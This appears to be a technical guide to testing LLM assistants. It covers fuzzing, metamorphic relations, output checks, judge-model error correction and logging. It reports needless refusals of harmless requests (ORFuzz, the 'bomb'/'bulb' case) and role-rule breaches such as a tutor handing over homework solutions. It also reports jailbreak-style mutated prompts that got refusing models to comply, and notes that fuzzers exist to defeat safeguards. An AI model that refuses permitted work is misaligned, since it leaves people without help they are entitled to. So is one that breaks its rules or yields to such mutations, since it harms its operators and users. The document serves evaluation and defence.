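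In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used mutated prompts to test in-car assistants, including a prototype from BMW. Their fuzzer describes each prompt as a list of features covering content (a bar, Italian food, a rating of at least 4), style (polite or slangy), and errors (missing words, fillers such as "hm", or sound-alike words). A language model turns the list into a sentence, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The assistant answers, and the fuzzer scores the reply. The fuzzer then takes the feature lists with the worst scores, swaps features between them, changes a few at random, and repeats the process with the new lists.

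The assistant fails a test if either of two scores is below 0.75. One measures how well the suggested venue fits the request. The other comes from a judge model and combines relevance (weight 0.55), directness (0.30) and a helpful next step (0.15). A fully relevant reply that offers a next step but scores zero for directness gets 0.70, so a correct but long-winded answer can fail. Compared with the verdicts of BMW staff, the judge's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms.

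Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random feature selection, a method that covers combinations of four features, and, for safety tests only, an earlier tool, ASTRAL. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as these baselines, and up to 4.3 times as many.

Many of those failures resembled one another. In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), the same team also rewarded prompts for differing from earlier failures, and ran over a million tests. The table shows average failures per two-hour run on an open-source navigation assistant. The last row gives the share of all failure types that each method covered.

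| Model in the assistant | Guided | Guided, rewarding variety | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | 114 | 72 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 56 |
| Failure types covered | 75% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

Across all five systems, random sampling and the best guided method both covered 78% of failure types. The team drew the same number of failures from each method, so these figures measure variety per failure. This is a little unfair to guided search, because a method that finds three times as many failures may still find more types overall. On BMW's car-control prototype, however, guided search found significantly more failures than random sampling on only one of three models. A team with little time to set up a search can reasonably start with random features.

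ORFuzz looks for needless refusals, where a model declines a harmless request because it looks dangerous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFUZZ*, give the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. ORFuzz has ten operators. Some make general edits such as shortening or translating a few words, some add alarming words, and some move the request to another setting ("How to make a cup?" becomes "How to make a cup in a jail?"). It chooses among them by a score:

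U = r / n + √(2 ln t / n)

Here r is the total reward an operator has earned, n is the number of times ORFuzz has used it, and t is the total number of uses across all operators. Suppose t is 100. An operator with a reward of 30 from 50 uses scores 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03, and one with a reward of 2 from 5 uses scores 0.40 + 1.36 = 1.76. ORFuzz picks the second, because five uses are too few to rule it out. A reasoning model also rewrites the operators' instructions based on which ones worked.

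Zhang and colleagues generated 450 prompts per method for each of five small open-weight models. On average, 6.98% of ORFuzz's prompts caused a needless refusal, compared with 1.91% for a method that rewrites harmful prompts into harmless ones, 0.58% for an adapted attack fuzzer, and 0.40% for simply asking a language model to write such prompts. The rates for ORFuzz ranged from 1.33% on Phi-3.5 to 16.00% on Llama-3.1. Without the rewriting of instructions, the average fell to 3.16%. (The paper's text gives 3.82%, but its per-model results support the lower figure.)

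*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tests realistic conflicts in which the user wants something that the model's instructions forbid. For instance, a student with homework due in an hour asks a tutoring assistant for the full solution. The tests cover a grid of 64 cells, which combine four types of request, four ways of pursuing it, and four principles that the role must uphold. A planner directs the search towards cells not yet covered and towards variations on conversations that led to violations. Another model plays the user and never sees the judge's scores, so that it behaves like a customer rather than an attacker.

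The researchers tested five roles with three models each, making 15 campaigns of 240 eight-turn conversations. RoleFUZZER covered at least 89% of the grid in every campaign, compared with 39–69% when a language model invented difficult users without the grid. High coverage is unsurprising for a method that aims at it, so better evidence of the grid's value is that using it exposed 26% more types of failure in the same number of conversations. Choosing cells at random also covered most of the grid eventually, but in campaigns where it passed 90%, it needed 193 conversations on average, compared with 116 for RoleFUZZER.

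As a tutor, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B clearly breached academic integrity in 83.6% of conversations. When playing a menacing game character, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B often carried on after the player had signalled distress (58% and 62%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem and kept dropping out of character (73%). A test that checked only for excessive menace would have missed Claude's failure.

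These percentages are useful for comparing methods, or two builds under the same search. They don't estimate how often ordinary users would see a failure, because guided fuzzers concentrate on weak spots and RoleFUZZER gives most of its simulated users a goal that conflicts with the rules. Other fuzzers, built to defeat a model's safeguards, use much the same loop and reward prompts that get the model to comply.

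### How many flagged failures were real

Nobody confirmed the individual failures that STELLAR and ORFuzz counted. Ghate and colleagues checked their judge on a sample of 80 conversations. Moshood and colleagues reviewed every candidate failure by hand and found that most were not real failures.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Three classifiers then voted on whether each reply to a variant was a refusal. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but apparently complied with a variant, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5. Three researchers checked whether each of these variants kept the original's harmful intent and whether the reply actually complied. Only 19 cases (6.1%) met both criteria, eight for Claude and eleven for GPT-5.5.

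In 159 of the 312 cases, the mutation had changed the intent of the request. In 94 others, the reviewers decided that the reply did not comply after all. Another 40 cases were unclear or divided the reviewers. Agreement among the reviewers was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.557, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

 Even if all 40 were genuine, fewer than one in five candidates would have been real.

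Repeated runs did not expose the false alarms. Moshood and colleagues sent each of the 312 variants four more times, and the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the replies as compliance. This is expected if a mutation has made a request harmless, because the model will answer it every time. Replaying an input confirms a crash in serving software, but here it shows only that the model's behaviour is stable.

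The false alarms were also unevenly distributed. Adding up the paper's counts by subject gives:

| Subject of the seed prompts | Flagged | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and other harmful content | 43 | 13 | 30% |
| Mental health and self-harm | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| Fairness and bias | 209 | 5 | 2% |

Fairness and bias was the only subject where Moshood and colleagues did not filter out harmless variants, because the classifier had mistaken some harmful prompts for harmless ones. Most identity swaps, which skip the meaning check, also fell under this subject. Weaker filtering probably explains part of the gap, although mental health prompts went through the filter and did no better.

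Reviewers found that 89.3% of a random sample of 150 variants kept the seed's intent, but only 28.2% of the flagged cases did, so checking only a random sample would have made the mutations look much more reliable. The figures differ because a model that refuses harmful requests will mostly comply with the few variants that are no longer harmful. The two models received about 3,400 variants of prompts they had originally refused. If the sample is representative, a rough calculation suggests that the classifiers flagged about 3% of the variants that kept the intent and well over a third of the others. As models get better at refusing harmful requests, faulty mutations account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

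The 19 confirmed failures still matter because they contradicted six of the nine documented claims for which the seeds allowed a refusal test. They came from 11 of the 167 pairs of model and seed that the test could assess, and five of the seven operators produced at least one. The true number may be higher, because people reviewed only what the classifiers had flagged.

### When a mutation changes the question

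A tester who counts a changed answer as a failure assumes that the mutation left the right answer the same. Let E(q) be the set of acceptable replies to prompt q, for the property being tested. A mutation m preserves the question if E(m(q)) = E(q). If the two sets differ, a changed reply may be correct, and only a reply outside E(m(q)) is a failure.

Small edits can go either way:

| Original | Variant | Should the reply change? |
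|---|---|---|
| "Refund order 4417" | "Refnd order 4417" | No |
| "Refund order 4417" | "Refund order 4471" | Yes, this may be someone else's order |
| "My lamp arrived broken" | "My lamp arrived" | Yes, there is no longer a complaint |
| "Can I cancel my order?" | "Can a person cancel my order?" | Perhaps, since the shop may let only the buyer cancel |

Both middle variants are very close to the original when compared letter by letter, and the last two are what LEST's deletion and person operators might produce. Similarity scores cannot determine whether such variants keep the original intent. All the variants in LEST's final set except identity swaps had passed the stricter meaning check. Of the flagged cases, 159 had changed intent and only 100 ended in an identity swap, so at least 59 cases with changed intent had passed that check.

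Whether a mutation preserves the question also depends on the property being tested. One of ORFuzz's operators turns "where is London?" into "where is Paris?". A test of factual accuracy needs a new expected answer after this change, but a test for needless refusals does not, because the model should answer both questions. Testing a weak property like this allows far more mutations, but any answer passes, including a wrong one.

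Testers can also use changes with a predictable effect. If the order number in a prompt changes from 4417 to 4418, the reply should refer to 4418. A rule like this, which relates the correct outputs for two inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Testers can check it without knowing the right answer to either prompt.

People sometimes disagree about whether a mutation has changed the question. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to assess supposedly harmless prompts from an existing benchmark for needless refusals, and the group judged about half of the prompts harmful. The volunteers split evenly on a request for help making a convincing replica of a university degree as a stage prop. Refusing that request may be overcautious or sensible, so a release gate needs a written policy to decide which.

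Differences in emphasis between prompts are harder to notice. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to rank genes from the same table using two similar prompts. The two prompts' lists of twenty genes ranged from nearly identical to almost entirely different, even when each prompt gave very stable results when repeated. The prompts stressed slightly different criteria, so some of the difference between the lists may have been correct.

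One remedy is to screen rewrites before looking at any results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two judges examine each paraphrase and dropped it if either objected on any criterion. On the 262 prompts that remained, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices. This suggests that the models are robust to careful rewrites of those questions, and that some of the sensitivity reported with unscreened rewrites comes from the rewrites themselves.

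### Rigid scoring or real sensitivity

The scoring can also make an answer look changed when it isn't. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording arises this way. They put questions from six benchmarks to seven models, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the question. They scored the answers twice, first by the usual rigid rules and then with a judge model that could recognise a right answer in other words.

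The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would write. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On a set of mathematics problems, where the rules could recognise equivalent expressions, scores varied little between templates under either method. Rigid scoring is therefore harmful when it cannot recognise equivalent answers, and a well-written exact check avoids the problem.

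*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports this argument. It scored several phrasings of each answer option and used the best-scoring one. This narrowed score gaps, including those between languages, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by up to 1.2 points on another benchmark.

But Hua and colleagues' own data contain evidence of real sensitivity. Human annotators judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For only 73% of the questions was correctness the same every time, and for a set of graduate-level science questions the figure was 52%. A stable average can hide these changes because gains and losses cancel. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gives the identity:

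accuracy of variant − accuracy of original = B − H

B is the share of answers that change from wrong to right, and H is the share that change from right to wrong. Suppose a new wording changes 12 of 100 answers. Five go from right to wrong (H = 5%), four go from wrong to right (B = 4%), and three go from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by only one point, but one customer in twenty now gets a wrong answer where the old wording gave a right one.

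A changed answer may also come from random sampling, which testers can check by sending the unchanged prompt again. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled each wording five times. Answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, where it answered only about 1% correctly, so its correctness had little room to vary. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found the same pattern in systems that look up documents before answering. Spelling errors and human rewrites lowered their accuracy by much more than the variation between runs.

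Some shifts are too large for scoring errors to explain. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), a paraphrase in Twi, a language of Ghana, reduced how often Qwen3-8B chose the answer endorsed in the prompt, from 70.8% to 4.2%. The scoring program could read all 48 replies. This is an extreme case from a small model in a language with little training text, and the paraphrase may have changed how strongly the prompt endorsed the answer.

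Hua and colleagues are right about averages on multiple-choice tests, and their result is a good reason to distrust older claims of large swings. But their argument applies much less to fuzzing, which looks for individual prompts that produce wrong answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a failure that no scoring rule could explain. Given one rewording of a school problem about four books, Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to answer, although the answer was still 188 mm.

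The practical danger for a release gate is that its verdict may depend on one wording of a prompt. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) examined whether small models were good enough for particular steps in an automated task, and repeated each pass-or-fail decision with three neutral paraphrases, keeping the data, threshold and statistical rule the same. It warns that a single-prompt result is fragile for models just short of the threshold, and advises anyone deploying them to test several wordings. Testing four wordings costs four times as much as testing one, but a team can limit the expense by adding the paraphrases only when the first result is close to the threshold.

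## Output integrity: how a test decides that an answer has failed

However a team generates its prompts, a reply fails if it lacks output integrity. A reply has output integrity if it is well formed, complete, uncorrupted, and faithful to its input and to the rules set for it. No single check covers all of this, so the table divides output integrity into five levels, with an example from the shop for each.

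| Level | Example of a failure | What can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Parses and fits the schema | The refund amount is text where the schema requires a number | Code, exactly |
| Complete and uncorrupted | The reply stops in mid-sentence, or Thai characters appear in an English answer | Code, exactly for replies cut off by the length limit and approximately for the rest |
| Consistent across inputs | "Refund due" for one wording and "no refund" for a paraphrase | Code if the answers are labels or numbers, otherwise a judge model or a person |
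| Supported by the supplied sources | The reply promises 30 days for returns when the shop's policy gives 14 | Code for values copied from a record, a judge model or a person for prose |
| Within policy | The reply talks a customer out of a refund the shop owes | Code for fixed limits, a judge model or a person for the rest |

A reply can fail at one level and pass at the others, so a test should score each level separately.

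### Truncated and corrupted text

The inference engine records why each reply ended, so code can find every reply that hit the length limit. If a model stops on its own after three of five steps, code can detect the omission only if the specification states how many steps there should be.

Corruption is hard to define. The misconfiguration that put Thai characters into Claude's answers also produced obvious syntax errors in code, which a parser would catch. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer will therefore pass some corrupted text.

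A character check needs exceptions. *TLPO* (2026) describes a detector that looks up the script of every character and flags any word containing a character from outside the target language. It exempts units of measurement, function names, email addresses and web addresses. Without those exemptions, a correct Korean reply about a 40 W bulb would fail. The detector also can't distinguish Spanish from English, because they share a script.

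### Metamorphic relations

Consistency checks rely on metamorphic relations, such as the rule that changing the order number in a prompt should change it in the reply. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the idea in 1998. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a system f, a metamorphic relation has the form

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

R_i is a relation between the inputs, and R_o is the relation that should hold between the outputs when R_i holds. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers should agree. A test fails when R_i holds and R_o does not.

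*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to determine whether a sentence about a man playing implied that he was performing. It first answered that the sentence left this open, which was correct because he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, which should not have changed the answer, it answered that the sentence did imply it. Another relation requires the answer to reverse when a tester swaps a parent and child in the text.

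Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. Where the data had reference answers, the researchers could compare the two kinds of oracle:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

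Nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers passed, because a model that is wrong once is often wrong in the same way after a paraphrase. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of correctness. The relations still found faults that the reference answers missed, because those covered only the original prompts.

The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false alarms was a mutation that changed the question too much or too little. Others came from errors in comparing outputs. A similarity score failed to match "unknown" with a phrase that had the same meaning, and the tests treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was related to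 Charles I.

Repeated runs did not remove these false alarms either. Among violations caused by a bad mutation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. Terragni suggests using the relations to detect regressions instead, by checking whether the failure rate rises after a change. If the test set stays fixed, many of the false alarms will be the same before and after.

### Support from sources, and policy

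Code can compare a value with a record, such as an order number with the order database. For prose, a person or a model has to read the reply alongside the source. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge model on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Two of the researchers rated the same answers, with access to the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The judge's ratings matched theirs on 88.3% of answers, and in nearly all the other cases the judge failed an answer that the researchers passed. Some of those answers were accurate but left out detail, so the rubric has to state whether missing detail counts as a failure.

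At the policy level, the first difficulty is finding a rule that a test can apply. Moshood and colleagues extracted 56 safety claims from the documentation of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that prompts could test only 29 of them. Even then, a test should not always look for a refusal. According to one claim, models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a reply that complies is consistent with it.

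Judge models also detect violations of some policies better than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. If a shop also sells product insurance, a judge that reliably detects threats may still miss bad insurance advice.

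### Four hard cases

If the assistant responds to garbled text by asking for clarification, a consistency check that compares this reply with the answer to the clean prompt will report a failure. Whether the reply is actually a failure depends on how much of the message a reader could recover. Cho and colleagues tested a mutation that turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and they list it among those that changed too much to expect the same answer, though many people would still guess the word. The specification has to state which facts must be legible before the assistant should act. For the shop, it could require the assistant to look up the order if the order number is readable and to ask for the number if it isn't, in which case guessing the number would be a failure.

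A customer types "Is the bomb included?" when they mean "bulb", and the assistant refuses to answer. The specification has to state whether the assistant should answer the words as typed or the evident intention, and how much of the conversation counts as evidence. It also has to distinguish a refusal from a clarifying question such as "Do you mean the bulb?" The tester should send the corrected message several times to rule out random variation as the cause of the refusal.

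**Valid JSON can contain false values.** *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including one from the researchers' own company, on extracting facts from documents and transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, produced valid output that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference. Even on ordinary text, no model got more than 83.0% of values exactly right.

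Part of that gap comes from strict scoring. "United States" scored zero where the reference was "American", as did correct values in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. A specification therefore has to state, for each field, which source is authoritative, which variants are acceptable, whether order matters, and what to return when the source has no answer. An address field might accept "St" for "Street", but a refund amount should match to the cent.

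Exact matching can fail a correct answer because it is in the wrong language. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence, which told the model to ignore it, before 500 English trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave 58% of its answers in Hindi script, and the share that exact matching counted as confidently wrong rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. The researchers then read the answers and found that, of 148 that had been right without the Hindi sentence and had switched script with it, 120 were still right. Counting those as correct lowered that share to 47.0%.

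A customer who can't read Hindi still can't use the answer. The sensible solution is to give two verdicts, as the reviewers' instructions in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) do. Reviewers score correctness without regard to language, then record the language as compliant, noncompliant, mixed, indeterminate (for a bare number or name, for instance), or absent because the reply is empty or a refusal. The specification has to state which language a reply should use when the message and the shop's documents are in different languages, and how much mixing to accept. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) is strict, requiring every line to be in the intended language.

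A specification also has to state when "I don't know" is a failure, which many don't. After the same Hindi sentence, Qwen-2.5-3B, another model Marwah and colleagues tested, said it did not know in 73% of cases, up from 35%. Its accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, but its rate of confidently wrong answers fell by 25 points, which looks like an improvement.

### The arithmetic of judge error

Suppose a team tests 10,000 replies, of which 1% are bad. Its judge model catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

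| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.85% of replies, nearly six times the true failure rate, and only about 15% of its flags (90 of 585) are real failures. A judge can therefore classify about 95% of replies correctly even when most of its flags are false alarms. The rarity of real failures also helps explain why reviewers upheld only 19 of Moshood and colleagues' 312 candidates.

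If the team knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can work back to the true rate. Let b be the share of bad replies, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad replies it flags), and c its specificity (the share of good replies it passes). The share it flags, F, is

F = s·b + (1 − c)(1 − b) = (1 − c) + b(s + c − 1)

Solving for b gives

b = (F + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, b = (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, the true 1%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. That paper defines sensitivity in terms of correct answers, so s and c swap places in its version.

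The correction works on the total only. It estimates how many replies are bad but doesn't identify them.

### When the judge's error rates are uncertain

A team has to estimate s and c from human-labelled replies, and small errors in c greatly change the estimated failure rate when failures are rare. If the judge flags 4% of good replies instead of 5%, the same 5.85% flag rate implies that 2.2% of replies are bad. If it flags 6%, the formula gives a negative number, which the team would have to report as zero.

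Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the standard error of b is

√[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − b)²c(1 − c)/g + b²s(1 − s)/h ] / (s + c − 1)

where n is the number of replies the judge graded, and g and h are the numbers of good and bad replies that people labelled. Suppose people label 400 random replies and find 396 good and 4 bad. With the other figures as before, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% the team is trying to measure. Over nine tenths of the variance comes from the uncertainty about c, so having the judge grade another 100,000 replies would hardly help.

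If the team had ignored the judge and counted the bad replies among those 400, the standard error would have been 0.5 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise here. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge has its greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half the answers are bad. They examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to have an advantage, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

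When a release gate tests for rare failures, this suggests estimating the failure rate from human labels on a random sample and using the judge to find examples. In the example, about one in seven replies the judge flags is bad, compared with one in a hundred replies picked at random.

### When the error rates differ between builds

The correction also assumes that s and c are the same for the replies being graded as for the labelled ones. A new build can break that assumption just by writing differently. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge the safety of an assistant's replies with and without stored memories, and a person labelled 855 pairs. The table shows its results beside those for the legal answers, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

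| Source | Replies judged | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers | 97% | 15% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Assistant without memory | 95% | 5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Same assistant with memory | 99% | 17% |

Memory raised the share of unsafe replies from 9.7% to 20.7% according to the person's labels, and from 13.3% to 33.6% according to the judge's, an increase almost twice as large. If a team measured the judge's error rates on the version without memory and used them to correct its result for the version with memory, it would estimate 32.0%, still far above the 20.7% from the person's labels. The correction would remove very little of the error.

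The mistake can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

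The reason lies in s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Since the correction divides by J, a low value magnifies any mismatch between the models. Starting from labelled answers for each model separately, and using the judge only to refine the estimate, gave the right direction but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. In mathematics, the judge's J did not differ detectably between the two models, yet the shared correction still turned a near tie into an 8.9-point deficit for Gemma. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

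### How reliable judges have been

The figures above come from particular tasks, and on other tasks the errors can go in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests replies against human rights standards, the judge model Fanar missed about fourteen violations for every compliant reply it wrongly flagged. Adding examples to its prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. One judge's safety filter also made it refuse to grade some replies, disproportionately those that broke the standard. If a gate leaves these missing verdicts out of its average, the build will look better than it is.

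Stronger judges do well on some tasks. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, and three people labelled about 1,000 of the replies. As judges, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label on 90.8% of these replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% of those for which it returned a valid verdict. The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of a set of about 20,500 replies. The sets differ, but the gap suggests that the judges share some errors. If so, adding a second judge gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

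A judge's reliability also depends on the grading procedure. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a chat-based exam in which the grader, GPT-5.2, updated its assessment after every turn and gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A different model that graded each finished transcript from scratch gave the top grade to two. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 grade the finished transcripts the same way and found that the procedure, not the model, had caused the difference. When grading turn by turn, GPT-5.2 had apparently given students too much credit for answers drawn out by detailed follow-up questions.

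Upgrading a judge can break a release gate even if the application stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific and sensible critique of each. This failure depended on the task and the prompt, and the same model could still tell good from bad in code review.

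Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it. If the scores bunch together, the team should not use the judge. If the ranking changes beyond normal variation, the team should rescore its earlier results. If all the scores merely move up or down, the team can recalibrate.

### Criteria drift

All these measurements use people's labels as the truth, but people change their standards while they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They gave nine practitioners a tool that generates possible checks for a model's output and selects those that agree best with the user's grades of example outputs. The task was to extract names of people, companies and the like from 100 tweets.

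The participants' criteria drifted in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any reply that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant gave a grade they disagreed with to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

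This was a small study of single sessions with one tool, but later work has found similar instability. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators still disagreed in a third round, after the researchers simplified the task. They tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. That is another reason to ask for a separate verdict at each level of integrity.

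When grading criteria drift, a judge's measured error rates change even if the judge stays the same. When the two participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns, some replies went from bad to good, and a judge still applying the old rule would have had more false alarms. A team that revises a criterion therefore has to regrade its labelled replies before it uses the correction formula again.

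Some researchers have responded by building tools that help users discover their criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which derives scoring criteria by comparing outputs that received different scores, instead of asking users to list their criteria first. Other researchers measure the drift. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports ratings of research ideas collected in two waves, with the same control ideas in both so that changes in the raters could be separated from changes in the ideas.

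A release team can revise its criteria freely while reading replies from earlier builds, then freeze them before grading the release candidate, so that nobody adjusts the standard to suit the result. It can also mix some previously graded replies into every round of grading. If graders failed 5% of those replies last month and fail 8% of the same replies now, their standard has probably tightened, so a similar rise in the new build's failure rate would be weak evidence of a regression.

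## Structured logs and the metrics computed from them

A team that revises a grading criterion can regrade its earlier replies only if it kept them. Its log also has to let someone replay a failure, trace it to a cause and count it correctly. Here is an invented record from one test of the shop's assistant:

```json
{
  "test": "t-02931", "build": "rc-118", "attempt": 2,
  "seed_prompt": "refund-017",
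  "mutations": ["paraphrase v3", "drop letters, random seed 81"],
  "input": "Lamp from ordr 4417 came in peices, can I get my mony back?",
  "model_requested": "shop-model-latest",
  "model_returned": "shop-model-2026-11-02",
  "prompt_version": "c41e7", "serving_software": "engine 4.2.1",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.7, "top_p": 0.95, "max_tokens": 300},
  "raw_output": "{\"refund_due\": true, \"order\": 4471}",
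  "stop_reason": "stop", "tokens_in": 812, "tokens_out": 14,
  "latency_ms": 1840,
  "verdicts": {"schema": "pass", "order_number": "fail", "policy_judge_v5": "pass"}
}
```

The customer's order number is 4417, but the reply refers to 4471. The reply matches the schema and the policy judge passed it, so only the exact check on the order number caught the error. The input shows that the fuzzer did not change the order number, and the stop reason shows that the length limit did not cut the reply off.

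### What a record needs

To replay a failure, a tester needs a log of the exact request, including the instructions, earlier messages, tool definitions and tool results. A log that kept only the customer's last message would not show the vLLM fault with Kimi K2, which began with an empty earlier message. Even with the exact request, a replay at temperature 0.7 may give a different reply, so the tester has to repeat it several times. If a failure depended on other requests in the batch, like the failures GRIEF found, the log must also include the content and timing of those requests.

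Settings can easily go unrecorded when a program leaves them at their defaults. The main runs in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), a comparison of judge models, sent no temperature, so the providers' defaults applied, and the researchers did not verify what those were. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running judge models, avoids part of this problem by saving the values its own program used, including defaults, along with the exact command and code version.

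To trace a failure to its cause, a team needs the version of everything that can change. A model's name is often only an alias, which the supplier can point at a new version. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested how well nine OpenAI and Anthropic models followed a schema written into the prompt. The requests named a dated version for only one model, and the responses gave one for two more. The responses from the other six gave only the alias. If one of those six changed between two test runs, a team could easily blame its own edits for the difference.

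Published evaluation results often omit details of how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) brought results from 31 formats into a shared one. On average across the formats, only 23% of rows included the temperature and 27% included the platform that ran the model. Such details can change a result considerably. LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge benchmark because the test software differed.

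Accurate counts require a log of every request, including those that timed out or returned nothing. The comparison of judge models had no error records in its saved results, but its researchers point out that this does not prove every call succeeded. JudgeArena saves the number of inputs, which can be compared with the number of graded rows to detect an interrupted or filtered run. Empty replies need their own label. Batzner and colleagues compared official benchmark records with their own reruns and found that an older model, Pythia, had empty official replies on one reasoning test and a score of zero. In the rerun, it produced text and scored low, but above zero.

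### Raw output and hidden failures

If the log has the raw output, a team can test a new rule on old replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed Verma's schema on 28 of 178 attempts (15.7%), mostly because text fields were slightly too long. When Verma raised the length limits and rechecked the same replies, only 10 (5.6%) failed. New replies generated under the relaxed schema failed 7.4% of the time, but from that comparison alone Verma could not have separated the effect of the new limits from a change in what the model wrote.

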